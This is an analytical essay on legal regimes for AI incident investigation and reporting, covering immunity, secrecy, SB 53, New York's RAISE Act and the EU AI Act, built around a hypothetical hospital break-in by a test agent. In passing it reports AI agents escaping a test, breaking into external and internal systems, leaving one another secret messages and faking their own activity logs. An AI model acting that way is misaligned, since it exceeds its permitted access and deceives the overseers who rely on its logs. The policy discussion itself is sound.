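The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigates accidents involving aircraft, ships and trains. The March 2016 version of the *Transport Safety Investigation Act 2003* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2003) sets out its powers, and the March 2024 version still lists the main sections. The bureau's functions exclude apportioning blame and providing the means to determine anyone's liability. Suppose Parliament copied this law for AI incidents and a similar bureau investigated the hospital break-in.

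Under section 32, the bureau could order the engineer to attend and answer questions, on oath if it wished. Refusing would be an offence, but the maximum penalty is a fine, whereas a witness who refuses to answer a royal commission can be imprisoned.

Section 47 removes the privilege against self-incrimination but gives the engineer more protection in return than section 6DD does. It bars the answer, and anything obtained "as a direct or indirect result" of it, from evidence against the engineer in civil and criminal cases. Unlike the American version, this derivative-use immunity covers civil cases, so the hospital could not use the colleague's message in a lawsuit against the engineer either. Prosecutors could still use a false answer in a criminal case against the engineer for giving it.

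This immunity covers only answers that the bureau has compelled, not volunteered accounts. ATSB investigators normally issue a compulsory notice to anyone directly involved, including the crew, the operator and the transport regulator, so that section 47 applies from the start. The bureau says it does this to encourage an open flow of information. A witness may bring a lawyer or a friend, but the bureau excludes investigators from the company, the regulator and the coroner from the interview. Under the same practice, the engineer could criticise the developer without anyone from its internal review listening.

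Section 47 protects only individuals. The company is protected by the rules on "restricted information", a category that includes every statement investigators obtain, their notes and analysis, and the information in documents that people produce to them under a notice. An investigator who discloses restricted information, even to a court, can go to prison for two years. Exceptions cover work under the Act and prosecutions for offences against the Act itself, such as hindering an investigation. Disclosure in a civil case requires the bureau to certify that it is unlikely to interfere with any investigation, and a judge then to decide that the public interest in the administration of justice outweighs any harm to present and future investigations. The bureau considers it highly unlikely that a record of interview would reach a civil court.

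Unlike APRA in the insurance managers' case, a regulator would not normally see what a witness had told the ATSB. However, the bureau can release restricted information where transport safety requires it, with tighter limits on personal information.

The secrecy also makes derivative-use immunity easier to apply. If police and witnesses had never seen the engineer's interview, prosecutors would have much less to prove than they did in Oliver North's case. Police might still get a lead from the bureau's public report, however.

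That report is inadmissible in civil and criminal proceedings, except at a coroner's inquiry into a death. It cannot name an individual without consent. The bureau can send a draft to those involved for comment, but an employer may not use the draft or a cockpit voice recording to discipline an employee. The nearest equivalent to a cockpit recording after an AI incident might be a recording of the call on which staff decided whether to stop a test. An agent's logs are a weaker comparison because they record what a machine did rather than what people said to one another at work.

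Under section 63, however, the rules on restricted information do not affect the powers of Parliament or a royal commission to gather information. If the government later appointed a commission into the hospital break-in, the commission could probably obtain the bureau's interviews and refer them to police. Section 47 is in a different part of the Act, so the engineer would keep the immunity for the answers and anything derived from them. The developer has no such immunity and would be much more exposed, and its lawyer would have to mention that risk before advising it to be frank with the bureau.

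### The American bar on accident reports

The United States protects its accident investigators' conclusions more than their sources. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars any part of a National Transportation Safety Board report on an accident from being admitted as evidence or used in a damages suit arising from a matter mentioned in the report. The rule, which goes back at least to the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, does not mention criminal trials.

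The National Transportation Safety Board's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2011) applies the bar to only one of two kinds of report. A claimant cannot use an accident report, which contains the board's own determinations, including the probable cause. The board does not object if a claimant puts in evidence a factual accident report, which contains the results of the investigator's work. The regulations quote a congressional report on the wish to keep the board "free of the entanglement of such suits", and they prevent its staff from giving expert opinions in court.

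If the same rule applied to the hospital break-in, the hospital could show a jury a factual report with the times of the alerts and the restart, but not the board's conclusion that the developer had caused the break-in by restarting the test too soon. The rule protects the board's impartiality well, but it would help a developer less, because a competent lawyer could use the facts to argue for the same conclusion.

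Courts treat cockpit recordings more cautiously. A party to a lawsuit can obtain one only if a judge reviews it in private and decides that the published transcript and any further parts already released to that party are not enough for a fair trial. The judge must then limit the recording's use to that case.

### Limited use under Australian cyber law

Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 protects information that companies share while an attack is still under way. A company affected by a significant incident can volunteer information to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, a federal official who organises the response. A limited-use rule restricts the purposes for which government may use this information.

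The permitted purposes mostly concern dealing with the incident. According to the National Office of Cyber Security (2026), the Coordinator can share the information to help federal and state bodies respond to the incident, or to advise ministers about it. For federal bodies, the first purpose does not cover the work of enforcement bodies. The office's *Your information* says the rule limits use "for civil or regulatory purposes" and is meant to give companies the confidence to engage early. That wording restricts criminal investigators less than civil regulators.

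Section 42 of the Federal Register of Legislation's *Cyber Security Act 2024* (2024) also restricts the use of volunteered information as evidence against the company, and section 43 prevents courts from compelling the Coordinator to testify about it. Section 41 preserves legal professional privilege, which would help a developer that wanted to share its lawyers' review of an incident. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Limited use obligation is now law* (2024) describes a separate rule for information that companies share with that agency.

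A limited-use rule covers the information the government holds, and a regulator with its own powers can still demand the same logs from the company. So the company can still face enforcement, but it is assured that the regulator will not use its request for help as evidence.

The rules on ransom payments are closer to the royal commission's exchange. A business above a certain size must report any ransom it pays to a hacker. In return, the legislation, published on the Federal Register of Legislation, limits how others may use the report and when it is admissible against the business. Australia therefore already compels companies to disclose some information and restricts how it can be used. However, these rules require only a short report, not days of questioning about who knew what.

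These laws are also designed for cases where the company with the information is the victim. In the Medicare breach, Services Australia was the victim and OpenAI's agent was the intruder. OpenAI might have counted as an affected company in July, when its agents took control of one of its own internal services, but it would be odd for a developer's protection to depend on whether its agent had also damaged the developer. A scheme for AI incidents would have to name the developer as a company that can report and be protected.

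### The Cyber Incident Review Board

The same Act created a Cyber Incident Review Board to review major incidents. UNSW's *IFCyber director appointed to Cyber Incident Review Board* (2026) reports that the government appointed the board's chair, Narelle Devine, and six standing members on 1 May 2026, weeks before the Medicare breach. The Record's *Australia launches cyber review board modeled on version disbanded in US* describes the board's reviews as "no-fault". Several members work for large companies, including Boeing Australia and the law firm Allens.

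The minister, the Coordinator, an affected organisation or a board member can refer an incident to the board, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Cyber Incident Review Board*. The board does not decide who was responsible, and its published reports leave out personal and classified information. The chair can ask for information or documents, and ignoring a notice to produce documents can lead to a civil penalty, according to the law firm Dundas Lawyers. The published report must omit commercially sensitive material if disclosing it would be unreasonable.

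The board could therefore obtain the colleague's message, but it can compel only documents, so it would need the engineer's cooperation to learn why the test restarted. A royal commission or an investigator with the ATSB's powers could require the engineer to answer.

| | What the law protects | Protection for the company | What others can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal commission (section 6DD) | A person's answers, and the act of producing a document | None | Derived evidence and the contents of documents |
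| Australian transport investigation | Interviews, documents given under a notice and the report; for individuals, also derived evidence | Through secrecy, unless a court or royal commission obtains the information | The company's own records |
| US accident investigation (section 1154(b)) | The board's report and its finding of probable cause | In damages suits only | Factual reports and the company's own records |
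| Australian cyber incident (limited-use rule) | Information that the company volunteers | Against most civil and regulatory use | Records that regulators obtain with their own powers |

### American reporting law and the RISE Act

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 applies a similar exchange to compulsory reports in the United States. It requires companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours. Litigants cannot obtain the report or records that the company made solely to prepare it, and cannot use either in court. Regulators generally cannot bring enforcement action based on information they obtained only through the report. Litigants can still obtain ordinary business records. The reporting duty depends on detailed rules, which the agency proposed in April 2024. It later moved its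 target for the final version to May 2026.

If Congress extended this model to AI developers, the hospital could not obtain the developer's incident report, but it could obtain the message that the colleague sent on the night of the test. The word "solely" would cause arguments, because engineers often write a review of a failure so that they can fix it, and the more useful the document was to them, the weaker its protection would be. A lawyer might therefore ask them to prepare a separate document for the government.

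The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect an AI developer from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use its product in their work. In exchange, the developer would have to publish documentation of how the model performs and how it is meant to behave. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly.

The bill would encourage disclosure about a model before anything goes wrong, and it would limit liability itself. Protected incident reporting covers what a company says after a failure, and the company remains liable if a claimant can prove the case from other evidence. The bill would not help with the hospital break-in, because nobody at the hospital was using the developer's product. The bill is closer to the liability exemption that Bessent opposed than to anything in the transport or cyber laws.

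### The objection from victims

The main objection is that secrecy can protect a negligent company from the people it harmed. Suppose the hospital had to cancel operations after the break-in, and its patients sued the developer. Under rules like the ATSB's, the best-equipped investigators in the country would have questioned everyone involved and worked out what went wrong, but the patients could not use the report as evidence and would probably never see the interviews.

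Supporters usually reply that the underlying facts remain discoverable. The patients' lawyers can question the engineer, and they can demand the developer's logs, messages and test approvals, because giving investigators a copy does not make the original secret. Supporters argue that the patients are no worse off than if nobody had investigated, since they would lose only material that might not exist without the investigation.

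This reply is fairly convincing for records, but less so for facts that records leave out, such as whether the person who approved the restart had read the warning. In a lawsuit, the engineer could claim the privilege that the safety bureau had overridden, or could remember less after two years. The patients would also have to pay experts to repeat work the bureau had already done, and their lawyers might not know which of thousands of test runs to ask for.

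A scheme for AI could reduce the problem by following the American distinction between facts and conclusions. The bureau would publish an admissible factual report, with a timeline of the alerts, the safeguards in place and the approvals. It would keep its interviews and its findings about causes out of court. Patients would then know which records to demand. But the developer would have less reason to cooperate, because the report would cover safeguards and approvals, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects to be the subject of future disputes.

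## The case for compulsory disclosure with no immunity

The hospital's patients could reasonably ask why the developer should get anything in return for explaining what happened. The developer chose to run a dangerous test and stood to profit from what it learned, while the patients lost their operations. On this view, reporting failures should be a condition of doing business, and immunity does not serve the public because the state would give up evidence against the people responsible to get information it can demand anyway.

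Voluntary disclosure also lets the company set the terms. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that the company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew. An inquiry with legal powers would not have to accept those limits.

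In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) add that when reporting is voluntary, companies that come forward attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Requiring every developer to report would reduce that disadvantage without promising anybody immunity. California, New York and the European Union have all taken this approach.

### Fifteen days in California

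California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

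Most of the definition requires actual harm. An incident counts if someone dies or is injured because the developer lost control of a model, or because someone stole or tampered with the numbers that determine how it behaves. It also counts if a "catastrophic risk" materialises, meaning a risk that a single event, such as an autonomous cyberattack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts without harm if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

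The hospital's developer might therefore have to report if a cancelled operation injured a patient, but perhaps not if everyone recovered. California faced this problem in 2026. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold".

Arnold and Llerena had also doubted in July that the law covered the incident, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood Research reported on the incident in August. According to Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Deception is now easier to argue than it was when Snow spoke, but OpenAI could still deny that a break-in with limited losses showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism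 of the definition is that a developer may have to finish its investigation before it can tell whether the law required a report. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A report under SB 53 must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it in "a short and plain statement" and say whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty. The law sets no penalty for individual staff.

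Nothing in SB 53 stops anyone from using a report against the company or its employees. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Whichever office sends it must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security, but the law does not restrict how the recipients use it. American courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it, so a statement in the report that someone had disconnected an alarm could help prove a negligence claim.

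SB 53 does exempt these reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets members of the public request government documents. This makes the reports confidential but does not give the developer immunity, which would restrict how a court could use the reports. A journalist could not use the Act to obtain the developer's report, but the hospital could sue and demand the developer's copy, and SB 53 would not keep that copy out of evidence. Royal commission testimony, by contrast, can be public but inadmissible against the witness, as it was in the HIH inquiry.

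### Seventy-two hours in New York

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's definition of a critical safety incident and requires the same four pieces of information, so it has the same gaps. Its deadline is much shorter. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition makes it harder to delay a report by leaving an internal review unfinished.

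Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. For large developers, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office may also write rules that require more information after an incident, so the state could ask for a fuller account without passing another law.

The RAISE Act exempts reports from the state's freedom of information law, but it does not bar their use in court. The office must consider sending the reports to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. The Act gives private citizens no new right to sue over a violation, but it preserves their existing rights, so the hospital could still bring a negligence claim.

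As a concession to developers, the Act preserves their right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as an effort to "dampen the sting of liability". It may make a lawyer slightly more comfortable about filing a report, but it is much weaker than use immunity, because the hospital can still read the developer's report to the jury even if the developer blames the outside firm that built its test environment.

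### Staged reports in the European Union

The EU's duty covers a wider range of harm. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines serious incidents to include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

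The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, offers providers a way to comply. A company that signs the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

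The code also requires much more detail than the American laws. The first report must cover the chain of events that led to the incident. The final report must include a root cause analysis, covering any failures of the company's safeguards, and describe related patterns such as near misses. This would come close to the information a safety inquiry would need about the hospital break-in.

It is less certain that the EU duty covers internal tests. One of the Act's explanatory notes, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, refers to a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model". This wording supports a duty to report a failed test, but a provider might reply that the Act regulates models on the EU market and that it never released the tested model.

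*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. The Commission can also fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. By comparison, California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for a larger company.

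The code describes a serious incident report as "not an admission of wrongdoing". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, doubts whether this will hold in practice. Even if it does, the provision gives less protection than an immunity. Reporting that an alarm was off need not amount to admitting fault, but a regulator could still use the report to prove that the alarm was off.

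The procedural rules are consistent with that reading. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) protects business secrets during proceedings for a fine, but it still lets the Commission disclose and use information "necessary to prove an infringement". Its limited-use rule instead binds lawyers who see the Commission's file on behalf of the accused company. They may use the documents only in those or related proceedings. The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires officials to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, but it does not affect any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law.

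| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
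| Public access to reports | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Bar on using the report against the company or its staff | None | None | None in the Act |

### Required records and *Byers*

Requiring the developer itself to report its failures conflicts little with the privilege against self-incrimination, because companies do not have that privilege in Australia (*Caltex*) or the United States (*Braswell*). EU law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a company supply facts and documents but could not make it admit an infringement. A provider might cite that case if the AI Office asked it to state that its safeguards had been inadequate.

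American courts have also limited the privilege for individuals who work in regulated activities. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a fruit wholesaler handed over sales records that wartime price controls had required him to keep, and prosecutors used them to convict him. He claimed immunity under the 1893 Act. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the privilege did not cover records the law required him to keep, so handing them over gave him no immunity.

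The court later set three conditions for this required-records doctrine in *Grosso v. United States* (1968). The government's purpose must be essentially regulatory, the records must be of a kind the person customarily keeps, and they must have "public aspects" that make them similar to public documents. Test logs that a safety law required a developer to keep would have a good chance of meeting these conditions, but the engineer's private notebook would not, because no law required the engineer to keep it.

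*California v. Byers* (1971) involved a duty closer to incident reporting. California required drivers involved in accidents that damaged property to stop and give their names and addresses. Prosecutors charged Byers with unsafe overtaking and with failing to stop. The state's highest court thought the law could force drivers to incriminate themselves, so it added a form of use immunity to save the law. The US Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the immunity was unnecessary.

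Chief Justice Burger, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, reasoned that the law regulated traffic and applied to all drivers, most of whom had committed no crime. He contrasted this law with those aimed at a "highly selective group inherently suspect of criminal activities", such as illegal gamblers. He called giving one's name and address "an essentially neutral act". Justice Harlan, who cast the deciding vote, accepted that the risk of incrimination was real, but gave weight to the state's need for the information and to how little a driver had to disclose.

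Supporters of compulsory disclosure can draw a fairly good analogy to AI, because training models is a lawful business and governments want incident reports mainly to prevent further harm. The American laws also require little more than notice that an incident happened. But the analogy weakens as the required report becomes more detailed. *Byers* does not establish that California could have made the driver explain, without immunity, why he overtook when he did.

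### When one person must explain

A company can report only what its staff tell it. After the hospital break-in, the developer would have to ask the engineer why the test restarted. The American privilege restrains the government, so a private employer can generally dismiss an employee who refuses to answer. If the engineer answers and the developer passes the explanation to a regulator, neither section 6DD nor an American immunity order protects the engineer. American judges have sometimes treated such answers as compelled when prosecutors were effectively directing the company's inquiry, but the engineer could not count on that.

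A reporting duty can therefore expose the engineer although it is not addressed to them. A cautious lawyer would probably tell the engineer to say little to the internal review, so even an honest report from the developer could be incomplete.

If a US regulator instead questioned the engineer directly, the engineer could claim the privilege. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in *DB v Consob* (2021) that a person could refuse to give a financial regulator answers that might establish their liability for a punitive or criminal sanction.

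Australia's Parliament could compel the engineer to explain the incident without granting any immunity, as it already does in tax law. This would extend the full argument for compulsory disclosure to individuals, but it would also repeat the result in *Mazerall*, where the prosecution used a witness's truthful answers to a royal commission as evidence. The claim that a business should bear the consequences of its own dangerous activity is much more persuasive when applied to a developer than to an employee who was on call during the incident.

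### The colleague as whistleblower

Investigators may not need the engineer's explanation if the colleague who sent the warning comes forward. The colleague faces little risk of prosecution and can hand over the message without infringing the engineer's privilege. The colleague would also be an independent source for the message if the engineer later received derivative-use immunity.

The colleague might still fear losing their job. SB 53 prohibits developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly on any investigation and share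 the disclosures with their directors quarterly.

These protections are fairly strong for the employees they cover. A dismissed employee need only show that reporting was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

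But SB 53's own protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They would probably cover the on-call team but might not cover a researcher who happened to see the agents escape, or staff at an outside testing firm. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

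The EU's AI Act relies on a general directive to protect whistleblowers. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter thought these protections had gaps. They recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel with anonymous communication, and the office opened one in November 2025.

None of these laws would give immunity to the engineer who approved the restart. An engineer who reported their own mistake might keep their job but still face a lawsuit or prosecution. Whistleblower laws therefore work best for people who saw the failure but did not cause it. A colleague could prove that the engineer had received the warning, but might not know whether the engineer read it.

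### A report without an explanation

Defenders of immunity can accept that the state can compel a report and still doubt that the report will be complete. The developer in the hospital case could comply with SB 53 by giving the date and writing that an agent it was testing internally had entered a hospital's computers without authorisation and that a patient was injured as a result. That report would be true but would omit the warning and the restart.

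Arnold and Llerena make much the same complaint about the existing laws, although they support compulsory reporting. They want to know how OpenAI detected the Hugging Face break-in, how long it took to respond and whether earlier incidents should have alerted it to the risk. Since a short summary would leave out most of this, they propose giving agencies the power to demand more detail and investigate. They also suggest allowing companies to combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem.

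Without immunity, the developer has a reason to keep its report short. If the hospital can use the report in court, the developer's lawyers will want to remove anything the law does not clearly require. A developer that expected to lose a $100 million lawsuit might even prefer to stay silent and risk a $1 million penalty. The EU's larger fines reduce that temptation, and its code makes it harder for a signatory to leave out an incident's causes.

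A duty to disclose incidents once a company discovers them can also discourage it from looking. Anthropic found its three incidents only by searching its old test runs. If each discovery could create evidence for a claimant, another developer might decide not to search. Legislators could require regular searches and penalise companies that skip them, which would uncover more information from developers' records without granting immunity.

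They could also let an agency question staff, as Arnold and Llerena's proposal for investigative powers might. But if an engineer claimed the privilege against self-incrimination, an American agency would still need an immunity order to compel an answer.

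## What the gap for derived evidence would mean in an AI incident

Supporters and critics of use immunity disagree most about derived evidence. In an AI incident, the size of the problem depends on how much the developer's records already show and how much only its staff know. A hypothetical version of the hospital break-in, with some facts changed, can test this.

In this version, the engineer gave the warning herself. She tells an Australian royal commission that she knew a network restriction was off, warned a colleague about it from her personal phone, and ran the test anyway. Nobody has charged her with an offence. The commission sends her evidence to the police, as section 6P allows.

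### Six consequences of one answer

Section 6DD keeps the engineer's answer out of any Australian court case against her. Canadian law, an American immunity order, or a safety-investigation statute modelled on the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's would each also keep it out of her criminal trial.

The phone message is more dangerous to her. It proves that she knew about the restriction before the test. The developer has no copy, so police would otherwise have had little reason to look for it. An Australian prosecutor could use the message unless the judge thought using it would make the trial unfair. A Canadian prosecutor would have to show that police would inevitably have found it, which is difficult for a message on a private phone. An American prosecutor would need an independent source, such as a copy that the colleague had given police before the engineer testified.

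Police would probably have interviewed the colleague anyway, because they would want to speak to everyone on the team. But a colleague who had ignored a warning might not mention it unless an officer asked. A Canadian court would therefore have to consider whether police would have held an ordinary interview and what the colleague would have said in it. The colleague might also claim the privilege against self-incrimination, and prosecutors might have to offer some protection in return for the testimony.

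The server logs depend least on the engineer. They would show when the restriction was off, which account started the test and what the agents did next. The developer has no privilege to claim, so police could demand the logs from it. If police did so without relying on the engineer's answer, prosecutors could use the logs under all four sets of rules.

Immunity gives the engineer much less protection from a regulator. After *X v APRA*, an Australian regulator could rely on her testimony to remove her from a role that requires its approval. The American and Canadian protections mainly concern criminal cases, so they would not help her much either. Secrecy like the Transport Safety Bureau's would help more, because the regulator would not normally see her interview.

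The hospital might also sue the developer for damages. Section 6DD does not protect an employer, but courts normally exclude statements made outside the courtroom as hearsay. A party's own admissions are an exception, and Australia's uniform evidence law can treat what employees say about their work as admissions by their employer. JD Supra's *Australian High Court* reports on *Commonwealth v Helicopter Resources* (2020), in which a company facing criminal charges objected to an inquiry questioning its employee. The High Court held that compelling the employee to answer did not compel the company, even if the answers might count as the company's admissions. The engineer's testimony could therefore help the hospital's case against her employer, although the hospital could not use it against her.

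The table shows only the effect of the immunity and secrecy rules, and assumes that authorities in the same country compelled the answer.

| | Australian royal commission | Canada | United States, with an immunity order | Safety-investigation statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answer, at her criminal trial | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Her phone message, at her criminal trial | Allowed, unless a judge excludes it as unfair | Probably barred | Barred without an independent source | Barred if her answer led to it |
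| The colleague's testimony, at her criminal trial | Allowed, unless a judge excludes it as unfair | Depends on what police would have learned anyway | Barred without an independent source | Barred if it results from her answer |
| The company's server logs, at her criminal trial | Allowed | Allowed, unless police needed her answer to find or understand them | Allowed if police obtained them independently | Allowed if police obtained them independently |
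| A regulator's decision about her | May rely on her answer | May generally rely on her answer | May rely on her answer | Regulator would not normally see her answer |
| A damages suit against her employer | Her answer may be usable | No immunity for the employer | No immunity for the employer | Her interview is secret unless a court releases it |

### What logs can prove without a witness

Most of the evidence of what the agents did would already be in the developer's records, unlike the hidden gun in ASIC's example. If police copy those records promptly, they can prove the break-in without the engineer's help. The choice between use immunity and derivative-use immunity therefore makes little difference to that part of the case.

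The gap matters much more for proving what she knew. The logs might show that her account opened the network settings twenty minutes before the test. A prosecutor could argue that she must have seen that the restriction was off, and her lawyer could reply that she had opened the page to change something else. The phone message would largely settle the argument. Hacking offences in both Australia and the United States require intention or knowledge, so a prosecution could depend on this one message.

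Even with the logs, police might need the engineer's answer to find one setting among thousands. They could reduce this problem by searching everything before she testifies. If that search found the setting, prosecutors could show that they did not need her help.

### Questioning someone who already faces charges

Australian courts have sometimes protected witnesses beyond what the immunity statutes require. The High Court did so for a royal commission witness in *Hammond v Commonwealth* (1982), which it later discussed in *X7 v Australian Crime Commission* (2013). Hammond was awaiting trial for conspiracy when a commissioner wanted to question him about the same events. Section 6DD would have kept his answers out of the trial, but it appears that the police who had investigated him would attend the hearing and prosecutors would receive the transcript. The court stopped the questioning because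 it was "very likely to prejudice him in his defence".

In *X7*, the court had to decide whether keeping compelled answers secret would solve the problem. Federal police had charged a man with conspiracies involving drugs and the proceeds of crime. While he was in custody, the Australian Crime Commission, a standing investigative body, summoned him and questioned him about the same matters. The examiner promised that nobody working on the prosecution would hear or read his answers. The man answered questions on the first day but refused on the second.

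The High Court held, by three votes to two, that the commission's statute did not authorise these questions. Justices Hayne and Bell, with whom Justice Kiefel agreed, reasoned that the questioning would harm the man's defence even if his answers stayed secret. An accused person may normally say nothing and make the prosecution prove its case, but someone who has admitted part of the case on oath can no longer choose a defence based solely on the prosecution's evidence. The judges thought only clear words in a statute could change the criminal process so much.

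Chief Justice French and Justice Crennan dissented. They thought Parliament had allowed the questioning and protected the trial by requiring the examiner to restrict publication of the answers if publication might prejudice the trial. They also noted that the commission's predecessor had worked under a statute that gave witnesses derivative-use immunity and let charged witnesses claim the privilege, and that Parliament had removed both protections in 2001. Hayne and Bell found this history of little help.

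Later in 2013, the High Court allowed a similar examination in *Lee v New South Wales Crime Commission*. To recover the proceeds of crime, the state's crime commission had asked a court to order the examination of people already facing charges, and the questions would have overlapped with the criminal case. The Rule of Law Institute of Australia, which campaigns for limits on official power, says the court split four to three. The majority relied on restrictions on how the information could be used and on the Supreme Court's power to refuse an examination order. According to the University of Melbourne's *The Third Part in a Trilogy on the Accusatorial Trial* (2014), the majority also thought the statute showed clearly enough that Parliament meant to override the right to silence.

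The engineer could not rely on *Hammond* or *X7* to avoid the commission's questions, because she faced no charge. If prosecutors had charged her first, she would hardly have needed those cases, since section 6A lets a witness refuse to give incriminating answers about a pending charge.

### Transcripts in the prosecutor's hands

The second *Lee* case is more useful to her because it concerned what happened to testimony after a hearing. In *Do Young (aka Jason) Lee v The Queen* (2014), the High Court heard appeals by a father and son whom a jury had convicted of drug and firearms offences. The New South Wales Crime Commission had questioned Jason Lee before he was charged, and Seong Won Lee when he already faced firearms charges and a drug charge was imminent.

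The commission's statute required it to prohibit publication of evidence if publication might prejudice the fair trial of someone who might be charged. The transcripts still reached the police and prosecutors before the trial. A lower court thought this had caused no miscarriage of justice. According to a High Court of Australia case note, the lower court found that nothing in Jason Lee's transcripts was relevant to the trial as it ran, and that prosecutors could have offered similar versions of the documents from other sources.

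The High Court unanimously quashed the convictions and ordered a new trial. The Rule of Law Institute of Australia's *Lee v The Queen* quotes the Court's objection to prosecutors being "armed with the evidence of an accused person obtained under compulsion". The lower court had asked whether the transcripts affected the trial, but the High Court thought the prosecution's possession of them had changed the nature of the trial.

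Suppose police had copied the developer's AI logs on the first day, giving them an independent source for every entry they wanted to use. *Lee* suggests that a conviction might still fail if prosecutors then unlawfully received the engineer's transcript.

The engineer's main difficulty would be the word "unlawfully". The University of Melbourne's *Lee v The Queen* emphasises that the disclosure in *Lee* breached the crime commission's own statute. But section 6P expressly permits such referrals. Mondaq's *Self incrimination, regulators and commissions* describes a general rule that giving a prosecutor the transcript causes a miscarriage of justice unless legislation clearly permits it.

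In *Macdonald v R; Maitland v R* (2016), a New South Wales court held that a statute allowed the state's anti-corruption commission to pass compelled evidence to prosecutors in certain circumstances. *Testimony before commissions*, an article in the lawyers' magazine LSJ, discusses the case and adds that a judgment about non-publication would weigh the accused's interests against others, such as the need to expose corruption. The engineer's lawyer should therefore ask the royal commission for an order restricting publication before she testifies, because a later complaint about an authorised referral to prosecutors could well fail.

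### *Strickland* and the hidden police officers

The strongest protection came in *Tony Strickland (a pseudonym) v Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions* (2018), where the High Court permanently stopped four prosecutions. The accused had all worked for the same company. Federal police suspected them of offences and invited them to interviews under caution, but they declined.

The police then used the Australian Crime Commission to make them answer. Six to nine investigating officers watched each examination from a nearby room without the witness being told. The examiner let police choose the witnesses and topics, and allowed recordings to go to police and prosecutors. The lead investigator wrote afterwards that the hearings had not added much intelligence but had locked certain witnesses into a version of events.

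The commission in *Strickland* questioned the men before prosecutors charged them, as in the engineer's example. But the High Court held that the questioning was unlawful. The commission could compel answers only for its own investigation, and it had none because it was just letting the police use its powers.

The case also shows how testimony can affect evidence that already existed. Investigators had used the men's answers to help select documents for the prosecution from tens of millions. The state's Court of Appeal had let the prosecutions continue, partly because the men could not identify evidence that prosecutors would have lacked without the examinations. It also thought a new prosecution team and directions to witnesses could keep the trials fair. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justices Bell and Nettle disagreed, because nobody had kept a proper record of who received the testimony or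 how they used it. The only sure remedy was therefore a new investigation by officers who had never seen the testimony.

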